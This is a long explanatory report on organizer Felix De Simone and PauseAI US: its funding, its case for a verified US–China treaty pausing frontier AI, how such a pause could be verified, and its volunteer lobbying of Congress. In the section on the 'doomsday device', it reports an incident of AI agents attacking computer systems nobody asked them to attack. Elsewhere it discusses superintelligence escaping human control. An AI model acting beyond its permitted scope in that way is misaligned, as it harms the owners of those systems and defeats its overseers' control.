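# Felix De Simone's grassroots organizing for an international pause on frontier AI

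## Who is Felix De Simone, and what is PauseAI US?

Felix De Simone is a political organizer and lobbyist who campaigns for a treaty to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. He is the organizing director of PauseAI US, an American nonprofit with a very small staff and a larger network of volunteers. His job is to turn public worry about AI into pressure on Congress by meeting with congressional offices and training volunteers to meet with the offices of their own members of Congress. The president negotiates treaties, and two-thirds of the Senate must then consent to them. So for now, De Simone is looking for people in congressional offices who believe a deal with rival countries is possible and will push for it.

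*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, along with the training runs meant to surpass them. A training run is the long computation, on thousands of specialized chips, that produces a model. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. *Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Fear of this outcome motivates the whole campaign. The rally notice *PauseAI Capitol Day of Action* cites scientists and whistleblowers who warn that superintelligent systems could escape human control and end civilization.

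In an *international pause*, several countries, above all the US and China, would agree to stop developing more powerful frontier AI until it can be made safe, and would verify each other's compliance. People could keep using the AI they already have. Verification is needed because neither government is likely to stop based only on the other's promise.

De Simone lobbies in two ways. In *direct lobbying*, an organization's own staff meet with lawmakers or their aides to make its case. In *constituent lobbying*, which PauseAI US usually calls "grassroots lobbying", voters call, write to or meet with their own representatives to make a case. The arguments may be the same in both, but a representative has an additional reason to listen when they come from a voter in the district.

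### From environmental campaigns to Washington

De Simone came to AI from environmental work. In November 2024 a reader of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, asked why anyone should expect him to be good at lobbying. De Simone replied that he had worked on statewide campaigns, mostly managing volunteers, canvassing and building coalitions, with some lobbying. He cited two successes, a clean energy bill in Massachusetts and a pollinator protection bill in California, and wrote that the legislatures passed both despite opposition from the fossil fuel and pesticide industries. He said he had met with about 60 legislative offices across the two states, which have 320 legislative seats between them.

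It is hard to judge how much he contributed to either result. He doesn't name the bills, he claims only to have "helped to persuade" the legislators, and a statewide campaign involves many people. A short biography in PauseAI US's *Gov't Action Kit* (2024), a plan for mailing information packs to politicians, makes a similarly modest claim: his advocacy "contributed to the passage" of the Massachusetts legislation and of California's restrictions on pesticides that kill bees. But PauseAI US is his employer and presumably relied on what he told it, so the biography is not independent evidence of his role. It also mentions campaigns in Michigan, work on ocean conservation, and volunteer groups of 40 or more people. He had also helped to lead the effective altruism group at the University of Chicago.

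This background suits the organizing in his current job better than the lobbying. Managing canvassers and volunteers is much the same work whatever the cause, but a state bill is a smaller and more concrete request than a treaty with China. De Simone described his earlier campaigns as predominantly grassroots, though he also mentioned meetings with federal offices, without saying how many.

An undated list of volunteer teams published by PauseAI, apparently from 2024, names De Simone as the leader of four of the 19 teams (Lobby, Oversight, Organisers and Comms). According to a different PauseAI version of the list, the lobby team was to email and meet with politicians, maintain the contact database and teach members how to lobby. The oversight team was to follow the other teams' progress, find people for them, and make sure that each had a leader and met regularly. That one person held all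 four posts suggests the movement had few people able or willing to run things.

De Simone has worked in Washington since August 2024. By the time of his November comment, he had spoken to 16 congressional offices and planned to speak to more than 50 others over the following six months. He was also running email- and letter-writing workshops for the public on Discord, the chat platform where the movement does much of its daily business. He attended the activist days attached to the United Nations' Summit of the Future as well.

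In February 2026, De Simone invited applications to an event that *PauseCon US* (De Simone, 2026) described as the organization's first nationwide conference on grassroots lobbying. The conference, later called PauseCon DC, brought volunteers to Washington that April for a day of training, meetings with their own members of Congress, and a rally outside the Capitol. At the rally on April 13, he introduced himself as organizing director of PauseAI US (*A future worth fighting for*), which is the latest dated confirmation of his title.

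### PauseAI US and its near-namesake

It is easy to credit PauseAI US with PauseAI Global's work, or the reverse. In *Pause AI and Stop AI*, Goldman (2026) reported for *Fortune* that Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. The name came from an open letter published two months earlier by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The movement spread and gained national chapters. Its international body is now PauseAI Global, a Dutch foundation.

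PauseAI US is a separate legal entity with a different leader, Holly Elmore, who founded it and is its executive director. She has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and used to research wild animal welfare at a think tank. PauseAI Global's *Legal information* lists PauseAI US as a California public-benefit nonprofit registered on January 24, 2024. A later edition gives the Dutch foundation's founding date as February 13, 2024, slightly after that registration. So PauseAI US was never a branch of the foundation, though the two worked closely for a time. The volunteer list that named Elmore as leader of the protest team also named De Simone as leader of four other teams.

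Elmore wrote in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* that "PauseAI is the overarching name of the movement". She runs PauseAI US, which is part of that movement. In late 2024, she told a donor on PauseAI US's fundraising page that the group was separate from PauseAI Global because it lobbies, US law regulates lobbying closely, and most lobbying happens within national borders anyway. She saw PauseAI Global as ideally an incubator for national organizations.

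Elmore also thought PauseAI US was better run than PauseAI Global, though she admitted she was biased. At that time PauseAI Global had no full-time employees, and Meindertsma ran it while also running a company. PauseAI US had three full-time staff, including Elmore. Meindertsma wanted to pay stipends to volunteers, whereas Elmore preferred to hire employees who would direct volunteers in protests and constituent lobbying. Her comparison is out of date. By 2026, PauseAI Global reported a campaign coordinated across 12 national groups and a London protest with 300 participants in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. Relations between the two organizations also got worse, and in 2026 PauseAI Global publicly withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US, the subject of the forum post *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*.

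Elmore sets PauseAI US's strategy, raises the money and does most of the talking to the press. Lee Green, whom she hired in late 2024, took over operations. De Simone is responsible for lobbying and volunteers, and on the fundraising page Elmore called him the group's "dedicated lobbyist", a role PauseAI Global did not have. The staff still numbered three at the end of 2025, and almost everything else depends on volunteers. On its donation page, PauseAI US reports more than 50 local groups in 25 states and 194 meetings with lawmakers. These are the organization's own counts, and the page doesn't date them.

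### Money

In the autumn of 2024, PauseAI US had only enough money to last until the end of the year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a major grant-maker for work on AI risk, had earlier given it several smaller grants but gave it nothing in its main funding round. The group was spending about $260,000 a year on salaries, about $24,000 on running costs, and up to $15,000 on events. It asked the public for $150,000 to last until the middle of 2025.

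The appeal raised $100,000. The ledger on the fundraising page shows that one donor gave $90,000, while the other gifts ranged from $50 to $5,000. Elmore estimated that the total was more than a third of the coming year's costs. The group closed the appeal once it had its own status as a 501(c)(3), the American tax category for charities. Gifts to a 501(c)(3) are tax-deductible, and in return the law limits how much it may lobby. That limit constrains an organization with De Simone's program, and may be another reason to rely on volunteers, whose unpaid calls and visits cost it little.

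PauseAI US's finances look better in 2026, though far from comfortable. Elmore projected a budget of about $440,000 and hoped to raise $1 million, partly so she could expand the staff beyond three people. The Future of Life Institute awarded the group $200,000 in May 2026, as the institute announced in *PauseAI US* (2026). If the grant was for a single year, it would cover a little under half of the projected budget. Its stated purpose is to raise public awareness and build community engagement, with no mention of lobbying or a treaty. Goldman described the institute as the largest single funder of the international movement, so both PauseAI organizations have received money from it. It is unclear how close PauseAI US has come to raising $1 million.

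The group has also been trying to raise $10,000 to license software for tracking constituents' calls to Congress. Nine supporters had given $6,375. Its staff were manually guiding callers through several steps and logging the calls in a Google form until the group could afford the software.

### What the organization demands

On a volunteering site, PauseAI US sums up its demand as "Don't build powerful AI systems until we know how to keep them safe." It wants governments to regulate the chips that companies need to train and run the most powerful models, pause training runs above a set threshold of computing power, and cooperate internationally so that no company or country could go ahead alone. Systems below the threshold would stay in use while researchers worked on making stronger ones safe. In an April 2025 recruitment post, *PauseAI US is looking for local group leaders*, the group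 calls for federal and state safeguards as well as a global treaty.

Computing power is a convenient basis for a limit because it is easier to measure than danger. Training a frontier model takes many specialized chips, which have to be made, sold and supplied with electricity. Whether states could enforce such a limit is better discussed with De Simone's case for the treaty.

PauseAI US does not claim that it needs the treaty to do good, and expects most of its effect to come from moving the *Overton window*, the range of policies that the public and politicians consider acceptable to discuss. On this view, asking openly for a full pause makes milder rules look moderate, and strong regulation without a pause would still be better than the present course. This reasoning is common among advocacy groups and plausible up to a point, but it makes the organization hard to assess, because nearly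 any shift in the debate can count as progress even if the treaty is no closer. De Simone emphasizes the treaty more in his public statements.

The group also claims a public mandate, describing its members as part of "the 70% of Americans who want to Pause AI" without naming a poll. Even if the number is right, telling a pollster that one favors a pause is very different from phoning a senator about it, and De Simone tries to get people who favor a pause to make those calls.

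### The record on De Simone himself

Little of the evidence about De Simone is independent. The sources in his own words are two forum comments from November 2024, the recruitment post of April 2025, the conference invitation, and the Capitol speech, which he published in his personal newsletter. All of these are advocacy or fundraising. They are good evidence of what he argues and what he planned, but weaker evidence of the results.

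PauseAI US provides the biography, Elmore's remarks to donors and a newsletter. The directory entry *PauseAI US* on Reletter lists newsletter issues from August 2025 to February 2026 on subjects such as the fight over federal preemption of state AI laws. These cover the organization's work, so not every result should be credited to De Simone. People who attended his events have also written accounts, such as *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, whose writer came away with a more favorable view of PauseAI's approach. Attendees can describe the training and meetings at first hand, but people who spend several days lobbying for a pause are not typical observers.

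Outside reporting such as Goldman's article could help readers check the group's account of itself. The article covers Elmore's background, her views on violence and her quarrels with other activists, but it doesn't mention De Simone.

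## Why does he want a treaty, and does the argument hold?

De Simone's case for an international pause rests on the claim that nobody will be able to control superintelligence. If that is right, the country that builds it first wins nothing, and the US and China have the same reason to stop. He adds that the US has made deals with dangerous rivals before, that each side could check whether the other was keeping an AI deal, and that superintelligence is not inevitable. He had already made most of these arguments in forum comments in November 2024. In his speech at the Capitol rally on April 13, 2026, he put them more dramatically and added the point about inevitability.

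De Simone opposes the *arms-race argument*, the claim that the US must build the most powerful AI first because otherwise China will. In 2024 he warned that if PauseAI US stayed away from Congress, groups making this argument would be unopposed there.

### The doomsday device

De Simone wants policymakers to think of superintelligence as a "doomsday device" that could end the world whichever country built it, rather than as a weapon. Countries race to get a weapon because it serves whoever holds it. He argues for his view only briefly in his speech, saying that humans came this far because of their intelligence and that vastly more intelligent machines could outsmart them.

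Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, another group campaigning for a ban, gives some of the reasoning in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). Miotti points out that engineers grow AI systems from huge amounts of data instead of writing them line by line, so they don't know how the finished systems work inside. Research on controlling these systems is also falling behind their abilities.

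Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, accepts much of this but believes developers can build AI safely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Yet two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described a swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. The incident is good evidence that current methods of control fail, but De Simone's strongest statements require that every future method will fail too, and the incident doesn't establish that.

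De Simone illustrates this gap in understanding with NASA, which inspects every part of a rocket and plans every maneuver. He asks his audience to imagine it launching crews on rockets it couldn't steer, with a 20% chance of blowing up, and says AI companies are doing the same with the whole planet aboard. The comparison is fair about consent, since astronauts volunteer and the public did not. But it overstates NASA's caution. The agency lost two space shuttles in 135 flights, and investigators blamed its safety culture both times. De Simone also goes too far in saying that no field of science, engineering or medicine would tolerate such a risk. Patients accept dangerous operations when the alternative is worse, and part of Amodei's case for AI is similar, since he expects it to cure most major diseases.

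The 20% also differs from a rocket's failure rate, which engineers can estimate from tests. De Simone says industry executives "routinely admit" to a double-digit percentage chance that their product could destroy humanity, but he names none of them. At least two have publicly given figures in that range. Amodei told an Axios event in September 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going really badly, though that phrase covers more than extinction. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has put the chance of AI annihilating humanity at 10 to 20%. Amodei and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed a 2023 statement that called mitigating the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, but it gave no percentage. The double-digit claim therefore has some basis, but "routinely" overstates it, and the numbers are personal guesses.

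### Does the race have a winner?

De Simone says the outcome will be the same whoever builds superintelligence first. Taken literally, this is true only if the probability of disaster is close to 100%. If it were 20%, the country that got there first would have an 80% chance of keeping control. He responds by calling the executives optimists, but the case for a treaty can hold at much lower odds of disaster than his rhetoric implies.

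A small example shows why. The numbers are an illustration and not his own. Let *p* be the probability of losing control. Building first and keeping control is worth *V* = 100 to a country, a catastrophe costs it *C* = 1,000, and a mutual pause is worth *R* = 50. Building first beats pausing only if

(1 − *p*)*V* − *pC* > *R*.

Solving for *p* gives *p* < (*V* − *R*)/(*V* + *C*) = 50/1,100, or about 4.5%. Above that, a country would rather pause than win the race, provided its rival pauses too.

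Now suppose the rival will build anyway. Coming second in a world that stays under control might be worth 20. The chance of catastrophe is *p* in either case, so building first beats coming second by 80(1 − *p*), which is positive for any *p* below 100%. The arms-race argument is therefore correct on its own assumption that China will not stop. What matters is how confident each government must be that the other is complying, and this depends heavily on *p*:

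| Chance of losing control | Value of building first | Value if the rival builds first | Confidence in the rival needed to justify pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | −31 | 94% |
| 10% | −10 | −82 | 55% |
| 20% | −120 | −184 | 27% |

Mediocre verification would be enough if the risk is as high as De Simone believes, but inspectors would have to be almost perfect if it is near 5%. People who disagree about whether a treaty is practical may therefore be disagreeing about how high the risk is.

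Some Americans would regard a world run by Beijing as a disaster in itself. If coming second is worth −500 instead of 20, the confidence needed at a 20% risk rises from 27% to 74%. But the example also assumes that joining the race doesn't change *p*, and two hurried projects are probably more dangerous than one. If the risk is 20% when only the rival builds, a country without a treaty is better off joining only if the total risk stays at or below about 26%.

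### What the nuclear treaties achieved

De Simone cites the Cold War as evidence that rivals can stop together. In 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the US, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They kept the ban, and it greatly reduced radioactive fallout. But the treaty covered only tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. It left out underground tests, largely because the countries couldn't agree on inspections. The two superpowers continued developing weapons underground and conducted more tests after the treaty than before it. France and China refused to sign, and China tested its first bomb the following year.

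The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a better model. The US and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch, including at the gates of missile factories. De Simone correctly places the treaty after Carl Sagan and his colleagues warned of nuclear winter, but negotiations over Soviet missiles aimed at Europe had opened in 1981, two years before that warning. The treaty ended in 2019, when the US withdrew and accused Russia of deploying a banned missile. American officials also complained that the treaty did not bind China. Still, it lasted more than 30 years, and a pause that long might give safety researchers all the time they need.

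In the forum comments he also cites nuclear non-proliferation, the precedent that critics attack most. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* notes that there were five recognized nuclear powers at the time of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and that four more countries have acquired the bomb since. It credits American security guarantees, more than the treaty, with keeping that number down. The record is less bad than it sounds, because India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined and then left. President Kennedy had also feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Miotti similarly argues that people doubted non-proliferation too, and that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

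Yet De Simone's own premise makes this precedent less useful to him. The world has lived with four extra nuclear powers because a country can own a bomb without using it. If superintelligence is a doomsday device, one country building it in secret is enough to end everything, so an AI treaty with the record of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have failed. That treaty also let the five leading powers keep their arsenals, whereas a pause would restrict the countries leading in AI the most.

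### The case against stopping

Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from California, argued in *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation* (2026) that no amount of regulation will stop AI development and that slowing down would let China "write the rules" for the next century. He was arguing against Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on building data centers. The Free Beacon similarly objects to a bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which would outlaw building more AI computing power in the US, as "unilateral disarmament".

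De Simone can reply that he wants a deal with China, under which both countries would stop and neither would gain the lead that Liccardo fears. That answers the charge of surrender, but a critic can still say that China won't sign, or will sign and cheat. The Free Beacon adds that cyberattacks are already common and that no sane leader would give up advanced defensive tools on the promise that others would punish an attacker. A pause would leave existing tools in use, so this objection applies mainly to the better tools that would have come next.

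Amodei's support for a pause depends on its terms. In November 2026 he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build it first. In December, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a pause if it were global and verifiable and included China. This is very close to what De Simone demands. In practice, they differ on whether such a deal is possible and what the US should do until it exists. Amodei wants to slow down, keep restrictions on chip exports to China, and seek coordination with Beijing where possible.

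The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, wants a treaty for a different purpose. In the summer of 2026, it called for a "verified slowdown" between the US and China that would delay superintelligence to 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence altogether but can make it arrive slowly enough to prepare. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) observes that the US could control frontier AI without a treaty, through domestic regulation, at least in the short term, if strong export controls and very strong cybersecurity preserved its lead.

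De Simone answers claims of inevitability by arguing that the AI lobby would not spend millions fighting regulation if regulation could change nothing. This inference is weak because a company might fight a rule that causes delay or helps a competitor, even if someone will build superintelligence in the end. The behavior of the companies' leaders is better evidence. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reported that Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman responded favorably when Amodei proposed slowing down. Karpf agrees with De Simone that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, since regulation changes what is profitable for companies to build, but he distrusts a slowdown policed by the industry itself.

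### Could each side check the other?

In the forum comments, De Simone names chip tracking, detection of large training runs, and reporting mechanisms on the chips as ways to verify a pause, but he doesn't explain them.

Chip tracking means keeping a register of advanced AI chips, from the factory to the data center, and checking that they are still at their registered locations. This is easier because few companies supply the chips. As Miotti notes, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and most of the designs come from Nvidia. But a register would first have to account for the chips that companies have already sold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, most of them outside the leading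 labs.

Large training runs need data centers that can use as much electricity as a small city, and these are hard to hide. Miotti cites researchers who used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. A satellite can show the building and its cooling equipment, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering questions for customers. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Aaron Scher, a researcher who has proposed a treaty of his own, lists the difficulty of telling benign AI work from dangerous work among the obstacles to verification.

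On-chip reporting is meant to fill that gap. A chip, or a device attached to it, would record how much computation the chip performed and which other chips it worked with, then send inspectors a tamper-resistant summary. Ideally, inspectors could confirm that nobody had run a banned training job, without seeing the company's secrets themselves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that cryptographic methods for doing this do not yet hide a model's architecture, which developers guard closely. The US and China would also each have to trust reports from chips designed in the other country.

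The same paper borrows a distinction from nuclear inspectors, who check that a country's declarations are both correct and complete. On-chip reporting can show that declared chips are doing what their owner says, but finding undeclared chips requires tracking and outside detection. The paper proposes six layers of verification, including features built into chips, separate monitoring devices, and human sources such as whistleblowers, so that a cheat who defeats one layer still faces the others. Much of the technology still needs to be built and tested, so although De Simone was right in 2024 that mechanisms existed on paper, governments could not have used them.

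### When training takes fewer chips

All three methods look for large amounts of computing, on the assumption that dangerous AI needs it. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on December 4, weakened that assumption. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in AI's abilities, and that outsiders have typically overestimated how much computation the company uses. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

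Inspectors might have to detect a training run that uses a small fraction of the world's chips. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, roughly 29,000 H100s, or about one in 700 of the world's supply by Epoch AI's estimate, would complete 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. A violator willing to take a year would need fewer than 8,000.

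The number of chips needed also falls over time. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an older estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability drops by a factor of three each year. For models from 2023 to 2025, the post puts the factor at 16 to 60. At the low end of that range, a job that needs 29,000 chips would need about 1,800 a year later. A treaty with a fixed limit on computing power would therefore soon permit the systems it was written to prevent.

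The day after Kaplan's post, the forum user backslashN (2026) called it "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring computing power, in *backslashN's Shortform*. One commenter pointed out that Anthropic was describing most of its models, so the strongest may well have used more computation, and that what matters is how much the dangerous abilities require. An international pause is meant to stop systems beyond today's frontier, which should take more computation than today's models. Another commenter thought secret projects were now easier than treaty designers had assumed, so a pause could not last as long. The fairest reading seems to be that verification can delay dangerous systems, but perhaps for much less than the three decades the missile treaty lasted.

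How much time a pause gains depends on whether it also covers research. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45. On that formula, cutting research computing by 90% with the same labor would slow progress by about 65%. So a treaty that restricted experiments as well as large training runs would slow the algorithmic progress that undermines it.

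But such a treaty would be much more intrusive, because inspectors would have to decide which experiments count. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) found that the simplest robust rule is to count everything an AI company does, and then worked out which safety and product work to exempt. Scher's treaty would restrict research as well. De Simone's list of verification methods includes no way to check research, which is the largest gap in his case that the pause is feasible.

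### What Beijing and Washington have said

China's government has shown interest in talking but has not agreed to stop. In September 2026, its commerce ministry announced that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that month, the two governments agreed to continue the talks in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Xi said the technology must develop under human control.

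The talks are further from De Simone's cause than the White House's name for them, "Super Intelligence Dialogue", suggests. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and that the Chinese statement says "AI". The announced commitments cover an exchange of views on risks and benefits and the incident channel, but they don't limit what either country may build.

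The agreement weakens the claim that Beijing will not discuss the subject, and it leaves Washington as at least as great an obstacle as Beijing. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Four days after Xi's visit ended, Trump gathered the heads of the AI companies at the White House for an accord. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

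## How does he lobby Congress and train others to do it?

De Simone started by lobbying congressional offices directly. In his first 16 offices, he met with both parties and focused on members of the House science committee, the Senate commerce committee and a bipartisan House task force on AI, which all deal with technology. In November 2024, he planned to visit the 50 or more offices still on his list, return to those he already knew, and hold a series of briefings for congressional staff. The briefings would cover extinction risk, the pause as a solution, and international coordination, and he intended to invite dozens of staffers to each.

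He doesn't seem to have publicly reported whether he met these targets. PauseAI US's later count of 194 meetings with lawmakers is large enough to include every meeting he planned, but the group doesn't separate his meetings from those of colleagues and volunteers. If the count is recent, many of the meetings could come from PauseCon DC alone. It is unclear whether the staff briefings took place.

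### What he tells congressional offices

The forum reader who questioned De Simone's experience also asked what PauseAI US's lobbying would add, since the Center for AI Policy, the Center for AI Safety and Palisade were already talking to policymakers. De Simone answered that many offices had never heard of loss of control until he raised it, so there was plenty of room for another group. He also thought the two centers worked mostly on domestic regulation, while he would argue for a treaty. Elmore added that PauseAI US would get its authority from ordinary supporters instead of prestige or money.

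De Simone's two answers are weaker now than in 2024. ControlAI reports that since mid-2025 it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff on extinction risk and the need for a global ban, which is nearly the same message as his. Some members also raise the subject themselves. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a House hearing on China and AI where Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi argued that nobody should release an AI system, American or Chinese, until they know it is safe. The volunteers Elmore emphasized are probably PauseAI US's more lasting advantage.

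De Simone thinks wording matters a lot in these meetings. He calls a pause "pro-safe innovation" so that it doesn't sound hostile to technology in general. He compares AI with aviation and nuclear power, which the government already regulates. He also prepares answers to reasonable objections and describes specific disasters with little jargon.

De Simone found offices more receptive to concerns about loss of control than one might expect, and "occasionally" receptive to the pause itself. The Center for AI Policy found that when its people raised a ban or pause on superintelligence research, staffers tended to stare blankly and end the meeting soon afterwards. He and the Center each had a strategy to defend, but his word "occasionally" suggests that he too had more success explaining the danger than winning support for a pause.

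### Turning supporters into lobbyists

One lobbyist can visit only a limited number of offices, and in nearly all of them he is not a constituent. PauseAI US addresses both problems by having supporters lobby their own members of Congress. The easiest way to take part is to write, and De Simone held online workshops for this. In a call drive, supporters phone their representatives' offices about a particular issue and then report the call on a form.

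PauseAI's *US Lobbying Guide*, credited to De Simone, is for people with no background in advocacy. It advises volunteers to request a meeting through their member of Congress's website, or by email or phone, to allow four to six weeks for it to happen, and to call if they get no reply within two weeks. De Simone recommends meeting with the Washington office rather than the local one, even if the meeting has to be online, because Washington staff handle policy while district staff mostly help constituents with government services.

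Next, the volunteer looks up the member's committees, bills and past statements on AI to connect the subject to something the member already cares about. That might be job losses for a member who works on labor issues, or AI use by terrorists or hostile states for one who works on national security.

The meeting usually lasts about 30 minutes and is almost always with staff. De Simone's sample agenda has five minutes for introductions, ten for the problem, five for the request and ten for questions. The volunteer explains the problem as a story, including why it matters to them personally. De Simone's example is a parent frightened about a child's future. The request should be specific, such as asking the member to cosponsor a particular bill, though the staffer will probably promise only to get back to them. The volunteer uses the questions to learn what else Congress is doing on AI and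 what the member wants from the session. The volunteer sends a thank-you email immediately, writes again two weeks later, and may ask for another meeting after a month or more.

The sample request is for a bill that would require outside evaluations of AI systems above a certain level of ability, not for a treaty. The sample story is also more about people using AI to make pathogens or hack nuclear launch systems than about AI escaping human control. De Simone may have thought beginners needed an easier case to make. By the time of PauseCon DC, volunteers were leading with the treaty.

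### The calls against preemption

PauseAI US claims to have prompted more than 5,000 calls and emails to lawmakers. In its appeal for calling software, it reports more than a thousand calls and says 500 of them helped to stop federal law from overriding, or *preempting*, state AI laws. The true number of calls may be higher because some callers never fill in the form used to count calls, but nobody outside the group has checked the count.

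Congress rejected preemption twice in 2025. Posts by PauseAI US show that the software appeal was already online on July 30, so the 500 calls probably relate to the first rejection. Republicans had put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into President Trump's tax and spending bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it. Even if all 500 calls went to senators, they would average five per senator.

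The calls could have helped despite the margin. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had agreed to a softer version of the moratorium and then backed out shortly before the vote, so outside pressure may well have mattered. But that pressure came from many sources. Tech Oversight Project's *Zombie AI Preemption Resurrects Despite Near-Universal Opposition* (2025) credits a coalition with the defeat. When the White House and its allies tried again that autumn, through the annual defense bill, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported opposition from leading figures in Trump's own movement, state lawmakers, attorneys general and members of Congress. That attempt failed too, although Quartz reported that technology and AI companies had spent $50 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of the year. PauseAI US was a small part of the winning side.

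Trump then tried to get around Congress with an executive order. The December 2025 order directed federal agencies to review state AI laws and potentially challenge them (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). By late April 2026, the agencies had missed several of the order's deadlines, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

Supporters of preemption in Congress have also begun combining it with safety rules. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding state laws for three years as part of a wider AI framework, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a Senate draft that would also override state laws, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government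 block unsafe models. Such bills present PauseAI US with a harder choice than the 2025 moratorium did, because the group wants federal limits as well as state ones.

The fight over federal preemption of state AI laws was still going on at the end of November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that EPIC had contested every federal attempt since the previous December. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, written after the midterm elections, Smith (2026) expected the patchwork of state laws to survive for now but thought a federal standard was possible.

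### PauseCon DC

PauseAI US scheduled PauseCon DC for April 11 to 14, 2026. Volunteers made signs, listened to local organizers and attended a lobbying workshop before their meetings on Capitol Hill on April 13 and 14. De Simone wrote that dozens of advocates from 18 states met with their representatives' offices.

The fullest account of the event is by an attendee who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that also wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The attendee came in a personal capacity and left impressed. They credit De Simone with scheduling meetings with staffers for at least sixty people, not counting cancellations. This spared the volunteers what the attendee considered one of the hardest steps in lobbying, but it also gave them little practice at arranging meetings. Volunteers dropped in on some of the offices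 that hadn't agreed to a meeting, left material and collected contact details so they could try again.

In the training, PauseAI US's leaders told volunteers to stay nonviolent, follow the law scrupulously and state their real fears frankly. This advice puts more weight on candor than De Simone's 2024 advice about making arguments palatable. A volunteer can follow both by saying plainly that AI might kill everyone while avoiding jargon. Elmore recommended "moralizing, confrontational advocacy" in her talk, but the workshop taught polite, professional conversation.

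Leaders also encouraged volunteers to treat the meetings as a beginning. One local organizer described contacting his representative's office repeatedly for weeks until it gave its support. A three-person staff can't do that kind of work for hundreds of districts.

### What the volunteers asked for

PauseAI US told the volunteers to first ask the member to support a global treaty halting frontier AI development and to publicly acknowledge the risk of extinction. A public statement is much easier to give than a vote, and it may make the next member less afraid of looking foolish. The third request, a moderate option, was to support the AI Risk Evaluation Act, the Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal.

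Volunteers also asked members of the foreign affairs and China committees to hold a hearing on extinction risk and a possible treaty, and members of the commerce committees to hold one on extinction risk and domestic regulation. They asked members of the Senate commerce committee to push for a floor vote on the Evaluation Act, which had been pending in that committee since September 2025. The MIRI attendee noted that the committee requests had a practical problem, because the members they visited were all Democrats and Republicans controlled the committees.

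The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would have the Secretary of Energy set up a program to evaluate advanced AI. Senator Hawley's office (2025) says in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* that developers would have to submit information about their systems before deploying them. According to PolicyRisk, releasing a model as open source would count as deployment, and developers who broke the rules could face fines of at least $1 million a day.

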